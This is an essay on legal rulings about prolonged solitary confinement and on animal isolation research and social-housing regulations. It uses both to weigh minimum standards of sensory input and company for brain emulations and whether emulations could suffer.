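Ilich Ramírez Sánchez, known as Carlos the Jackal, spent eight years and two months in isolation in French prisons, from 1994 to 2002. He had a small cell with a window, a television, newspapers and two hours a day in a walled yard. He couldn't meet other prisoners, but a doctor came twice a week and a priest once a month. One of his 58 lawyers visited him more than 640 times in under five years. Ramírez Sánchez objected that legal visits are not social visits, but the European Court of Human Rights counted them and described his isolation as "partial and relative".

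The French authorities renewed Ramírez Sánchez's isolation every three months, but in July 2000 the prison doctors stopped approving it. One warned that more than six years and nine months of strict isolation was bound to cause psychological harm eventually. But no doctor recorded any such harm, and Ramírez Sánchez said he was in perfect health. The Court found no violation of Article 3, by twelve votes to five. It did find that France had denied him an effective remedy, because until 2003 no French court would hear a prisoner's challenge to isolation.

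Ramirez Sanchez's resilience counted against him, and so did the danger he posed, although Article 3 is supposed to protect people regardless of their conduct. His dangerousness may explain why France isolated him, but it didn't make the isolation easier to bear. The dissenting judges at the European Court of Human Rights objected to the majority's reliance on a comparison with Rohde, a prisoner in Denmark who had spent only eleven and a half months in isolation.

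The length of isolation is a poor guide to the outcome, as one can see by setting the earlier cases the Court discussed next to the European Court of Human Rights' *Öcalan v. Turkey (No. 2)*, a 2014 judgment:

| Prisoner | Time in isolation | Conditions | Finding under Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohde, Denmark | 11½ months | Television, newspapers, language lessons, weekly visits | No violation |
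| Mathew, Netherlands | Over 2 years | Rain through the ceiling for months, tropical heat, often no access to the yard | Violation |
| Messina, Italy | 4½ years | Family visits behind glass, at most an hour a month | Complaint inadmissible |
| Öcalan, Turkey (2005 judgment) | 6 years | Only prisoner on an island, no television, lawyers often kept away by bad weather | No violation |
| Ilaşcu, Moldova | 8 years | No post, lawyer, daylight or heating; food withheld as punishment | Violation |
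| Ramírez Sánchez, France | 8 years 2 months | Television, books, frequent legal visits | No violation |
| Öcalan, Turkey (2014 judgment) | Over 10 years | Still the only prisoner | Violation |

Ilaşcu and Ramírez Sánchez spent almost the same time in isolation, but hunger and cold could explain why the Court reached opposite conclusions. The case of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan is more informative about company, because a decent cell evidently couldn't make up for the lack of it indefinitely. His cell was about 13 square metres, with air conditioning and daylight, and he had an hour a day in a yard. The Court accepted his isolation when it had lasted six years. In 2014 it found that the isolation had violated Article 3 until November 2009, when other prisoners joined him.

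In the European Court of Human Rights' *Babar Ahmad and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the judges had to assess isolation that hadn't happened yet, because Britain wanted to extradite six terrorism suspects to the United States. According to Fair Trials' *Babar Ahmad and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the suspects argued that conditions at ADX Florence, a federal supermax prison, amounted to torture or ill-treatment, and also objected to the very long sentences they faced. UK Human Rights Blog's *Abu Hamza and Babar Ahmad can be extradited to USA* (2012) reports that the Court allowed five of the extraditions. The Court again considered the isolation relative, because prisoners at ADX had television, letters, telephone calls and some chance of moving to a less restrictive unit. It noted that it had never named a period after which isolation becomes inhuman, but repeated that isolation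 can't go on indefinitely.

The Court adjourned the case of the sixth man, Haroon Aswat. Fair Trials' *ECHR Aswat v the United Kingdom* explains that he had paranoid schizophrenia and was in a secure psychiatric hospital. In 2013 the Court ruled that extraditing him would violate Article 3. A week after the Babar Ahmad judgment, the Court ruled against Poland in *Piechowicz*, partly because the prison had done too little to offset almost three years of isolation with stimulation and human contact.

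Norwegian courts disagreed about the isolation of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in 2011, although they applied the same test to much the same facts. In 2016 the Oslo District Court found a violation, mainly because he had spent nearly five years in isolation without enough contact to compensate for it. An appeal court reversed this in 2017, giving more weight to his spacious quarters, his contact with staff and the lack of clear evidence that isolation had damaged him. The European Court rejected his complaint in 2018. He sued again and lost in the district court in 2024. By then he had a kitchen, a games console, budgerigars and regular meetings with another prisoner.

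### How Ontario arrived at 15 days

Two Canadian appeal courts ruled on administrative segregation within three months of each other. Federal prisoners in segregation got at least two hours a day outside their cells, and the law set no maximum stay. The government argued that this wasn't solitary confinement under the Mandela Rules, because prisoners got time for a shower on top of the two hours. The Ontario courts rejected this argument and found that perfunctory exchanges with staff were not meaningful contact (*Canadian Civil Liberties Association v. Canada (Attorney General)*, Benotto, 2019).

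In the other case, *British Columbia Civil Liberties Association v. Canada (Attorney General)*, the expert witnesses agreed that there should be a limit but disagreed about its length (Fitch, 2019). Haney and Grassian supported 15 days. Paul Gendreau, who had run the 1972 experiment in a Canadian prison, testified for the government and recommended 60 days.

In *British Columbia Civil Liberties Association v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), the trial judge, Leask, found that segregation puts every prisoner at significant risk of serious psychological harm. He thought that the lack of human contact did the most damage, that sensory deprivation contributed, and that not knowing when the segregation would end made the harm worse. He also found that many prisoners were likely to suffer permanent harm, usually as an intolerance of company. The follow-up studies are too weak to support the finding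 of permanent harm with much confidence. The government didn't challenge any of these findings on appeal, so the appeal judges never had to decide, for example, whether the Colorado study was better evidence than Haney's interviews. Citing the ruling as proof that isolation causes permanent damage therefore means relying on one judge's view of the witnesses he heard.

Fitch and his two colleagues upheld the ruling that the law was invalid because it authorised prolonged, indefinite isolation. They considered 15 days a "defensible standard", but did not decide whether a 15-day limit with narrow, modest extensions would also be constitutional.

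The Ontario court went further and imposed the limit. The lower-court judge had accepted that isolation could do harm within 48 hours, but he refused to set a maximum because he thought staff could monitor prisoners and take them out when they deteriorated. Benotto replied that monitoring detects harm only after it has happened. Even Robert Morgan, a government witness whose meta-analyses had found fairly modest effects, said only that daily visits would probably detect prisoners whose mental health was already impaired. The law also required staff only to "consider" a prisoner's health, so they could comply and still decide that something else mattered more.

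Benotto also held that the lower judge should have compared segregation with life on an ordinary prison range. He had instead imagined a prisoner whose segregation for more than 15 days prevented an outbreak of violence, and concluded that the harm wasn't always out of proportion to the benefit. In her view, whether the authorities had a legitimate reason for the treatment was irrelevant.

These are good arguments for a fixed limit, but not for 15 days in particular. According to the findings she accepted, harm first appears at 48 hours, brain activity changes within seven days, and isolation that continued indefinitely would cause permanent harm. The number came from the Mandela Rules and from Méndez's testimony. The lower judge noted that Méndez had moved from judging each case in context to supporting a fixed rule because governments had agreed on one in 2015. But Méndez had proposed that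 limit to them, so his testimony and the Mandela Rules are not independent evidence for 15 days.

Both courts also struggled to protect prisoners with mental illness. Benotto agreed in principle that they should not be segregated, but she could not tell from the evidence which illnesses made isolation of any length cruel. She hoped the 15-day limit would reduce the risk to these prisoners in the meantime. Fitch set aside Leask's outright ban on segregating mentally ill or disabled prisoners, partly because nobody had defined the group.

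The Ontario court gave the government 15 days to comply. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Solitary segregation or a structured intervention unit* (2019) reports that the court later granted two extensions but refused to extend the deadline past 18 June 2019, and that Parliament replaced segregation with structured intervention units that year.

### Vulnerability and procedure in the United States

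Haney's interviews at Pelican Bay were part of the evidence in Madrid v. Gomez (1995). Judge Thelton Henderson ruled that the prison's isolation unit was unconstitutional for prisoners who were already mentally ill or at unusually high risk of becoming so. For everyone else, he thought conditions came close to the limit of what people can tolerate but did not violate the Eighth Amendment. Most of the prisoners the experts had examined had been there for three years or less, and he declined to speculate about the effects of ten or twenty years.

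A later lawsuit, Ashker v. Governor of California, raised that question on behalf of men who had spent more than a decade in the unit. No court answered it, because the parties settled in 2015. California agreed to stop isolating people just for belonging to a gang, to give fixed terms in isolation for serious offences instead, and to keep nobody in Pelican Bay's isolation unit for more than five years against their will. The five-year limit is about 120 times as long as the one in the Mandela Rules, and it shows only what a large prison system was willing to accept.

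In Wilkinson v. Austin (2005), the US Supreme Court considered how a state may choose people for a supermax prison. Ohio's supermax prison allowed almost no human contact, held people indefinitely and made them ineligible for parole. The Court held that this combination entitled prisoners to some procedural protection, but that Ohio's procedure was adequate because it gave them reasons, a chance to respond and regular review. The justices did not decide whether the conditions were cruel. In its 2010 submission in the extradition case *Babar Ahmad and others v United Kingdom*, the ACLU claimed that US law in practice gives prisoners little or no procedural protection against being put or kept in solitary.

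Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether long isolation can violate the Eighth Amendment by itself, so a prisoner's case may depend more on the state than on the number of years spent alone. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit ruled against Virginia for holding death-row prisoners alone for 23 or 24 hours a day, relying on research about the psychological risk. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that officials should have known it was unlawful to keep a man with a serious mental illness in solitary for decades without a good reason. But in 2021 the Fifth Circuit rejected the Eighth Amendment claim of Dennis Hope, who had spent 27 years in isolation in Texas.

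### What a rule for emulations could copy

Ontario's comparison would transfer well to emulations. To judge whether an isolated emulation is being mistreated, one would compare it with the same emulation running with normal input and company, regardless of how useful the isolation is. The European approach is riskier to copy, because if judges may consider a prisoner's dangerousness when they assess severity, an operator will expect them to consider the value of an experiment too.

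The European idea of total isolation could be more useful for emulations than it has been for prisoners, because an operator can easily cut an emulation off from everything. A rule could prohibit total isolation, apart from listed exceptions. But the Court treats isolation as total only when it is both sensory and social, so an emulation in complete darkness with an hour of conversation a day would be in merely relative isolation. Separate minimums for sensory input and social contact would close this gap. They would also stop an operator from offering a television instead of company, a substitution that seems to have helped France's case.

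Courts that judge all the circumstances together can take account of differences between people, but the Breivik rulings suggest that nobody can predict the result. A fixed limit is more predictable. An Ontario inquest jury designed a better one than the Mandela Rules after Ashley Smith, 19, died in 2007 following more than a year in continuous segregation. Fitch reports that the jury recommended at most 15 consecutive days, then at least five days outside segregation, and no more than 60 days in a calendar year. The break and the yearly maximum would stop a prison from stringing permitted stays together. In 2023 the European Court found a violation in a case from Estonia, where a prison had enforced one disciplinary term in solitary after another.

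The courts' requirements for reasons and review would also suit any exception to the limit. The European Court expects the reasons for continuing isolation to become more detailed and compelling over time, and both it and the British Columbia court call for independent review of those reasons. A schedule of reviews is not enough. Edward Snowshoe killed himself in 2010 after 162 days in Canadian segregation. The officer who conducted his five-day review had never met him, and nobody held his 60-day review.

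Requiring proof of individual harm would be a mistake. That requirement let Ramírez Sánchez's good health count in favour of isolating him, and it would be worse for emulations, because an operator could restore a damaged one from an earlier checkpoint and present it as healthy. Benotto avoids this problem by relying on foreseeable risk. Vulnerability should count, but if courts can't say which illnesses make isolation intolerable for humans, an operator is unlikely to know which errors make it intolerable for an emulation. It would be safer to set a general limit that protects the more vulnerable than to rely on identifying them.

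Other parts of these rulings make sense only for prisons. Judges accept that lawful imprisonment involves some suffering, and they ask whether isolation adds too much to it. Emulations are not serving a sentence, so this allowance doesn't apply to them. Prisons also isolate people to stop them from attacking others, planning an escape or being attacked. An emulation could occasionally pose a similar danger, for example by harassing other emulations, but most operators would isolate one to save money or get cleaner data. These reasons are weaker than the ones that failed to justify prolonged isolation in the Ontario case.

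American courts require that officials knew about the risk as a way of deciding what counts as punishment. Applied to emulations, this requirement would give an operator an incentive not to investigate the risk. Constitutions mainly restrict governments, and the European Convention binds states, so most of these protections would not apply to a private company running an emulation, even if a court agreed that the emulation was a person. A minimum standard of sensory input and social contact for emulations would therefore need a law or contract that applies to operators directly.

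## Learning from social housing rules for animals

Rules on housing animals apply directly to the laboratories, dealers and owners who keep them, and a rule for emulations would likewise have to apply to whoever runs them. The animal rules are also based on stronger experiments than the prison rules, because researchers could decide which animals to isolate and for how long. But the most famous experiments used infant animals, and much of what they found does not apply to adults.

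### Monkeys isolated from birth

Harry Harlow's group at the University of Wisconsin put newborn rhesus monkeys alone in closed chambers for 3, 6 or 12 months. *Total social isolation in monkeys* (Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, 1965) reports that one of the six monkeys isolated for three months refused to eat after release and died five days later, but the survivors were soon playing almost normally. The monkeys isolated for six months hardly played with normal monkeys of their own age. Those isolated for twelve months did not play at all, and the researchers cut the tests short because the normal monkeys kept attacking them.

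In monkeys, longer isolation clearly did more harm, which the prison studies could not establish for people. McKinney, Suomi and Harlow (1975) report in *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates* that the effects are worst when isolation is total, starts at birth and lasts at least six months. Monkeys isolated this way spend most of their time rocking, huddling and clasping themselves. As adults they hardly ever mate normally, and some attack dominant males, which a socially experienced monkey would not do. McKinney and colleagues rule out the shock of leaving a bare chamber as the cause, because letting isolated monkeys get used to the test room first made little difference.

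The chambers took away far more than company, so these results can't show which loss did the damage. A milder procedure called "partial isolation" comes closer, because infants live in separate cages where they can see, hear and smell other monkeys but not touch them. Zhang (2017), in *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, concludes that these infants develop the same kinds of abnormal behaviour, though less severely. Seeing and hearing other monkeys evidently doesn't replace living with them.

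Most early attempts to reverse the damage had little success. Normal monkeys of the same age attacked the isolates. Heated cloth dummies calmed the isolates, but their social behaviour stayed clumsy. Showing them slides during the isolation worked less well than company did. Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, then tried younger companions. They put four males that had spent their first six months alone with four normal females three months younger, at first for two hours a day, three days a week. The isolates huddled in a corner and the females clung to them. Within weeks the isolates were clinging back and playing. By the age of one they explored, moved about and played almost as much as the females.

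The experiment had only four isolated monkeys and no untreated group for comparison, although earlier isolates had not recovered like this. In 1975 Melinda Novak and Harlow reported substantial recovery even after a full year of isolation. Starting treatment early may help. One female isolate first lived with an infant when she was 12 years old. After 20 weeks she was far more sociable, but she still bit and slapped herself as much as before.

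In *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity*, Conti, Hansman and colleagues (2012) analysed the health records of 231 rhesus monkeys that researchers had randomly assigned at birth to grow up with their mothers, with other infants, or with a dummy mother and some time with other infants. The monkeys raised without their mothers had worse long-term health, and a normal social environment later in life did not make up for it. None of them had grown up in total isolation, so an infant's health depends partly on who its companions are.

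### Isolation after infancy

According to lecture notes from Columbia University, isolating monkeys after 18 months of age did not cause the extreme syndrome. Adults do still react to living alone.

*Recognising depression in non-human primates*, a 2025 review, describes two experiments on adult macaques that moved from group housing to new cages, some alone and others with a partner. Because every animal had moved, the comparison separates the effect of being alone from the effect of moving. In the larger experiment, which lasted four weeks, 55% of the 20 monkeys housed alone sat hunched, a possible sign of depression, and they hunched significantly more than the 20 housed in pairs.

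In the other experiment, 12 monkeys spent eight days alone and 12 spent them with a familiar partner. The monkeys housed alone slept less but did not hunch more. All of them then returned to their group for two weeks before spending another eight days in the same conditions. This time the monkeys housed alone hunched more and moved less. So a second spell alone may be harder than the first, and a rule that restarts the count of days alone after every break would not account for this. The reviewers add that none of the 12 monkeys housed alone showed enough signs for long enough to count as depressed.

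Some effects are harder to classify as harm. In *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys’ affective responding*, adult monkeys living alone took food from beside frightening objects more readily than monkeys with a partner, and showed less emotion. But they reacted more strongly in the "stare near" condition of a test with a human intruder. The first result alone might suggest that solitude makes monkeys calm. Some of the comparison animals met their partner only through a grate or for part of the day, so limited contact may be enough to change these reactions.

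The effects of isolation depend on age in rodents too. In 2012 Manabu Makinodan and colleagues isolated mice for the two weeks after weaning. The insulation around nerve fibres in the prefrontal cortex developed abnormally, and housing the mice with others afterwards did not correct it. Isolation that started two weeks later did not have this effect. The same year, Jia Liu and colleagues found that eight weeks of isolation also disrupted this insulation in adult mice, but their behaviour returned to normal after some weeks with other mice.

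Young rats may need only a little company if it includes play. In the 1970s Dorothy Einon and colleagues found that an hour a day of play-fighting prevented some of the lasting effects of isolation, but an hour with a rat too drugged to play did not. These experiments are some of the most useful evidence for a contact minimum because they varied what the companion did, not just whether there was one. However, they covered only a few behaviours in juveniles and don't show that an adult rat would be content with an hour.

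### Flies that sleep less

The fruit fly is the animal closest to being emulated, and isolation also changes its behaviour. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Chronic social isolation signals starvation and reduces sleep in Drosophila*, kept male flies in groups of 1, 2, 5, 25 or 100 for a week. The solitary flies lost sleep, mostly during the day, but a single companion prevented this. The solitary flies also ate more, although they had never run out of food, and the gene activity in their heads resembled that of starving flies.

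One or three days alone did not reduce the flies' total sleep, but five or seven days did. The fifth day may just be when the difference became large enough to detect, rather than a time limit, because sleep declined progressively over the week and each group had only about 30 flies.

*Social Isolation Causes Behavioural Abnormalities and Reduces Synaptic Proteins in the Brains* (Kaur, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports that male flies isolated from the egg onwards slept less, while isolated females slept slightly more by day. Both sexes approached other flies less often and kept further away from them. The isolated flies had never mated, whereas the others had, which could explain part of the difference between the two groups. Testing only females for lost sleep would have missed these social changes.

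In an October 2026 preprint, *Environmental modulation of social isolation-induced sleep loss in Drosophila*, Castillo, Gugala and colleagues tested whether sights, smells or touch from flies living behind a divider could substitute for company. The isolated flies lost sleep even with all three cues together, and cramped space made the sleep loss worse.

None of this shows that a solitary fly suffers. The finding also may not apply to an emulated fly such as Eon's, which largely lacks the hunger and hormones that seem to be involved.

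### What four sets of rules require

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Environment enhancement to promote psychological well-being* (2014), usually cited as 9 CFR 3.81, covers primates kept by American dealers, exhibitors and research facilities. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) covers vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, in research. Its Annex III, *Requirements for establishments and for the care and accommodation of animals*, contains the clause on social housing.

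Laboratories that want US federal health funding must base their animal care on the National Research Council's *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, last revised in 2011, although it is not a law. The *Guide* matters most for laboratory rats and mice, because the US Animal Welfare Act excludes those bred for research. Switzerland's Animal Protection Ordinance of 2008 goes further than the others by regulating pets.

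| Rules | Who should have company | Contact for an animal kept alone | Who can allow exceptions | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US primate regulation | Primates of species that live in groups | Sight and sound of compatible primates | A vet, for health or well-being; the facility's committee, for science | Every 30 days for most veterinary exemptions; at least yearly for scientific ones |
| EU directive | All animals except "naturally solitary" ones | Sight, sound, smell "and/or" touch | Member states, for scientific, welfare or health reasons | No interval; only the "minimum period necessary" |
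| US *Guide* | Social species | Sight, sound, smell and touch where possible | The committee and vet, for experimental or veterinary reasons | Regular, with no interval |
| Swiss ordinance | Social species, with details for each | Depends on the species | The canton, for example for a single old horse | Temporary permit for the horse |

The American regulation requires facilities to write a plan with "specific provisions" for primates' social needs, in line with professional standards and the vet's directions, but it does not require them to house primates together. The Southwest National Primate Research Center's *Environmental Enhancement Plan* (2025), for example, includes a dedicated behavioural staff and procedures for each species. A primate housed alone must normally be able to see and hear others. For an infant, that is roughly the partial isolation that produced abnormal monkeys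 in the laboratory. The regulation requires special attention for infants and young juveniles but leaves the details to the vet.

The regulation also isn't a binding minimum in the sense used here, because it allows exceptions for research, and the researchers who most need an exception are the most likely to get one. A facility's own committee can exempt a primate from the whole plan for scientific reasons. Similarly, a primate restrained for more than 12 hours must get at least one continuous hour of free movement a day, unless an approved experiment requires continuous restraint.

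The review periods seem to be the wrong way round. A vet who exempts a sick monkey for its own good must review the decision every 30 days, unless the condition is permanent. When a committee exempts a healthy monkey for an experiment, the review can wait a year, perhaps because research plans change more slowly than illnesses. But the scientific exemption is the one where the animal's interests conflict with the facility's, so for emulations it should get the more frequent and more independent review.

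European rules make social housing the default and require laboratories to justify keeping an animal alone. Winnicker (2013), in *Challenges and opportunities of implementing EU standards for social housing of rodents*, points out that this is stricter than the older advice that rats and mice "should" live in groups. However, the rules join the types of contact they require with "and/or", so a laboratory could arguably comply without allowing any touch. Most of the time limits are also vague. The species section of the annex sets two firm limits, four hours alone at a time for dogs and 24 hours for cats, but the annex does not explain either number.

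The Swiss ordinance is the most specific about who counts as company. A guinea pig must live with at least one other guinea pig, and human attention is not a substitute. A cat may live without other cats if it has daily contact with people or can see another cat. Dogs must have daily contact with people and, where possible, with other dogs. A horse must be able to see, hear and smell another horse, donkey or similar animal.

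Under the guinea pig rule, when one of a pair dies, the owner has to find the survivor a new companion. The new animal will probably outlive the survivor and then need a companion itself. A Swiss breeder, Priska Küng, became known for lending out guinea pigs so that owners could end this cycle. A rule requiring company for emulations would create a similar problem when an emulation's only companion is switched off.

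The main provisions have changed little recently. The opening requirements of the American regulation had the same wording in spring 2025 as in 2014. A 2024 amendment to the European annex added standards for zebrafish, cephalopods and songbirds, and member states have to apply these standards from December 2026.

### When company does harm

A rule that simply required company would lead to some animals being injured. Normal monkeys attacked Harlow's isolates without provocation, so the animals most deprived of company were also most at risk from it. All the rules make some allowance for this. The European annex requires careful monitoring when an animal joins an established group. The American regulation calls for housing overly aggressive primates separately and for judging compatibility by observation as well as professional practice.

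Adult male mice are the hardest common case for social housing rules. Males kept together may fight, sometimes to the death, and the risk depends on their strain, their age and whether they grew up together. Yet Pascalle van Loo and colleagues found in 2001 that male mice tended to prefer being near a familiar male to being alone. A laboratory can therefore do harm by separating males that get along or by housing males that fight together. The general clauses on company in the American regulation and the European annex don't mention sex, so they address this problem only through the word "compatible".

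Housing animals together by default is wrong for a solitary species. Rolf Gattermann and colleagues mapped 30 burrows of wild golden hamsters in Syria and found no more than one adult in any of them. Adults caged together often fight, and the loser can't get away as it could in a field. An emulated hamster might be worse off with an emulated neighbour than alone, even if the neighbour can't injure it, because being chased could still frighten it. Other hamsters still matter to a solitary hamster, though, because adults have to meet to mate and the young grow up with their mother and littermates.

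A contact minimum for emulated animals therefore has to depend on the original's species, sex and age. An hour of company a day, for example, would be far too little for an infant monkey, possibly enough to prevent some effects of isolation in a young rat, and too much for an adult hamster. Even species may be too broad a category, since two male mice from the same litter may live together peacefully while either would fight a stranger. The rule could set defaults by species, sex and age, and let observation of the particular animals override them.

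### Rules written before the evidence was complete

People recommended company for captive primates long before anyone had tested it properly. The National Academies Press' *Essentials of a Program to Provide Psychological Well-Being* opens with the primatologist Robert Yerkes, who in 1925 asked for "congenial species companionship" along with fresh air and clean food. Harlow's experiments supported the advice for infants but didn't show how much company adults need or how to tell whether they have enough.

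In 1985 the US Congress told the Department of Agriculture to require a physical environment that would promote primates' psychological well-being. The department's inspection service, APHIS, issued the final rule in 1991. The rule mostly required facilities to have a plan for providing such an environment, instead of setting minimum amounts of social contact or stimulation. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that this was not the minimum standard Congress had asked for, but an appeals court upheld the regulation in 2000.

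Facilities were unsure what a plan had to contain, which APHIS's *Animal Welfare; Draft Policy on Environment Enhancement for Nonhuman Primates* (1999) tried to clarify. The Refinement Database's *Final Report on Environmental Enhancement to Promote the Psychological Well-being* criticises leaving a primate in a barely enriched cage until it shows distress, because that was never the purpose of the law. It also argues that encouraging one kind of normal behaviour, such as foraging, isn't enough. A plan can be adapted to each species and improved as knowledge improves, but it is harder for an inspector to enforce than a numerical standard, and the facility has a lot of say in what it promises.

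The European approach works better when we don't know how much isolation an animal can stand, because it starts from how the species lives and requires anyone who wants to depart from that to justify it. An emulated animal would by default have the social life of its original, so an emulated hamster would live alone. The operator would have to justify any exception to somebody outside the project, and the exception would last for a stated period. This could work before anyone has studied isolation in emulations, although it assumes that the emulation still has the social needs of the animal it came from.

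## Deciding whether the findings justify a binding rule for emulations

Everything researchers know about isolation comes from living bodies. Applying it to an emulation takes an argument with four premises:

1. Isolation harms the original person or animal.
2. The harm runs through processes in the brain.
3. The emulation reproduces those processes.
4. The emulation is conscious.

If all four are true, isolation probably harms the emulation too. Nobody can be certain of them, so whoever writes the rule has to decide how likely they must be before the rule becomes binding.

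### Sandberg's principle of analogy

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for deciding how to treat virtual animals. People should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

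Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so he prefers to be "better safe than sorry". He is giving advice about how to act, without claiming that emulations feel anything.

The principle works well as a default, and it supports giving an emulated animal the social life of its original. But it doesn't specify how much burden is justified for the sake of safety. Fruit flies sleep less when they are alone, so a strict reading would require company for every simulated fly, even on a hobbyist's computer. The principle also assumes that the emulation resembles its original in the ways that matter, and a poor copy may not.

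### How well the premises hold up

Isolation harms infant monkeys but probably not adult hamsters, and most men in the disputed Colorado study did not get steadily worse. The premise that isolation is harmful therefore has to specify the species, the age and the length of isolation.

A binding rule also has to specify the kind of isolation it covers, because no study has removed all sensory input, not even Lilly's water tank study. An emulation with no senses connected could be much worse off than his subjects, or better off if cortex without input enters something like sleep.

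Some of the harm in prisons has causes other than the brain's response to solitude, such as assaults or late medical treatment. Other harm starts in the brain but depends on the glands, whose hormones then act on the brain, so an emulation can suffer it only if its builders included the glands.

Builders have reasons to simplify emulations. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe an emulation as a long series of compromises between accuracy and the resources it requires. For example, halving a simulation's time step typically doubles the computation. They add that some processes, such as cell metabolism and the regulation of blood flow, may affect behaviour in ways that are very hard to detect without specific tests.

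Linssen and Koene want to measure an emulation's fidelity partly by how well it performs a wide range of skills. Such tests would detect an emulation that has forgotten arithmetic. But someone who never feels lonely can still do arithmetic, so an emulation could pass most of the tests even if its response to isolation were missing or distorted, and the operator might find out only by isolating it.

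A wiring diagram doesn't settle the matter either. In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn points out that the worm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons and that scientists have had its full wiring diagram for decades. Yet in his view, nobody has produced a working simulation. He takes this as evidence that mapping a brain's structure isn't enough to recover its function. But it may only mean that the worm's map, like the fly's, leaves out properties that researchers could still measure.

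*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's conditions for suffering, which require more than consciousness. The system also needs a model of itself, the ability to produce negative states, and "transparency", which roughly means that it experiences these states as real and its own, not as representations. If an accurate emulation of a person is conscious, it should meet all of these conditions, because the person does. A fly model without hunger or hormones may contain nothing that could make a state bad for the fly.

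If each of the four premises is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. In practice they are not independent, because reproducing more of the biology makes an emulation more likely both to contain the harmful processes and to be conscious.

### Five ways isolation could do harm

How much of the harm carries over to an emulation depends on how much of the animal its builders include. In the table, a brain-only emulation has no body. A partly embodied one, like Eon's fly, has a body with some senses and movements but little physiology. A full emulation also has the organs that act on the brain, and a world detailed enough for all its senses.

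| Pathway | Brain only | Partly embodied | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of patterned input | Yes, in every sense, unless the operator supplies signals | Yes, in the senses the builders left out | Only if the operator cuts off the senses or the world is empty |
| Unmet social need | Probably, if the model includes the chemistry of motivation | Same as brain only | Yes, if nobody else is there |
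| Stress hormones | Only the first step | Usually only the first step | Yes |
| Sleep and body clock | Only if the model includes the chemistry; no daylight | Same, but daylight is possible | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, and it is complete | Yes, but less | Only if actions change nothing that matters |

Loss of patterned input slowed the alpha rhythm of Zubek's volunteers even though their eyes and ears were healthy, so at least part of this effect occurs in the brain. A brain-only emulation would be more exposed to it than any volunteer was. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* goes further and claims that an emulated brain couldn't function properly without a body and an environment. That is plausible for a brain that receives no signals at all, but the brain needs the signals rather than the body itself, and an operator could supply them artificially.

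In 2020 Livia Tomova and colleagues reported that after 40 volunteers spent ten hours alone, their midbrains responded to pictures of people socialising much as they did to pictures of food after ten hours of fasting. The experiment showed that isolation causes craving, but it did not show damage. It also suggests that the need for company arises in the brain, so an emulation could be lonely without a body. This would only happen if the emulation included dopamine signalling, which a simple model of electrical activity may leave out.

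When an animal is under stress, the hypothalamus signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol (corticosterone in rats and mice). The blood carries the hormone back to the brain, where it affects memory, mood and the stress response itself. A brain-only emulation has the start of this loop but can't complete it unless its builders simulate the hormone level separately. Leaving the hormone out wouldn't necessarily keep the emulation calm, and might make it feel ill even in good company, since people whose adrenal glands fail are exhausted and often depressed. The evidence that isolation acts through these hormones is also mixed, since the McGill experiments found no consistent rise in them.

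**Sleep and body clock.** The brain's main clock is a cluster of about 20,000 neurons in the hypothalamus. It keeps time through genes that switch each other on and off over roughly 24 hours, and light entering the eyes resets it. An emulation that modeled only the brain's electrical activity would lack these genes, so it couldn't drift out of step with the day as people in caves do. But the need for sleep also builds up chemically while an animal is awake. If an emulation reproduced the build-up but not the recovery, it might be permanently tired, however much input and company it had.

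**Loss of control.** A brain-only emulation can't act, so it has no control over its situation. Lack of control could affect an emulation accurate enough to include the brain circuits that rats use to detect control. But it probably matters only when there is something unpleasant to escape, so it would mainly make the other harms worse.

The harms most likely to affect a brain-only emulation are therefore lost input, loneliness and lack of control. These are also the harms an operator can do the most about, and addressing them does not require simulating glands.

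Low fidelity in an emulation can remove a harm or create a new one. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, and that we would have a duty to look after them. Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, compared the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. According to Linssen and Koene, memories could be lost or distorted if the scan misses connections. An emulation that forgot everything after a minute might not get bored in the dark, but it would also forget any promise that the darkness would end. A crude emulation of a person may therefore need at least as much protection as an accurate one, provided it can feel anything at all.

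### Whether a program can feel anything

The most fundamental objection is that an emulation would reproduce everything a brain does without feeling anything. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) doubts that computation is sufficient for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an interview with Anil Seth, gives one reason to doubt that emulations would be conscious. Some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. Even that might not be enough for Seth, because a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. According to a review, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he is open to artificial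 consciousness in systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". An emulation on an ordinary computer probably wouldn't qualify.

Eric Mandelbaum raises a different doubt in *The prospects of whole brain emulation* (2022). As Chomanski explains it in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form, and on the particular hardware that does this. An emulation would then need far more detail than its proponents expect, perhaps below the level of single neurons.

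A rule might have to apply only to emulations with very high fidelity if Mandelbaum is right. But if Seth is right, an ordinary program could not feel anything however detailed it was, so the rule would protect nobody.

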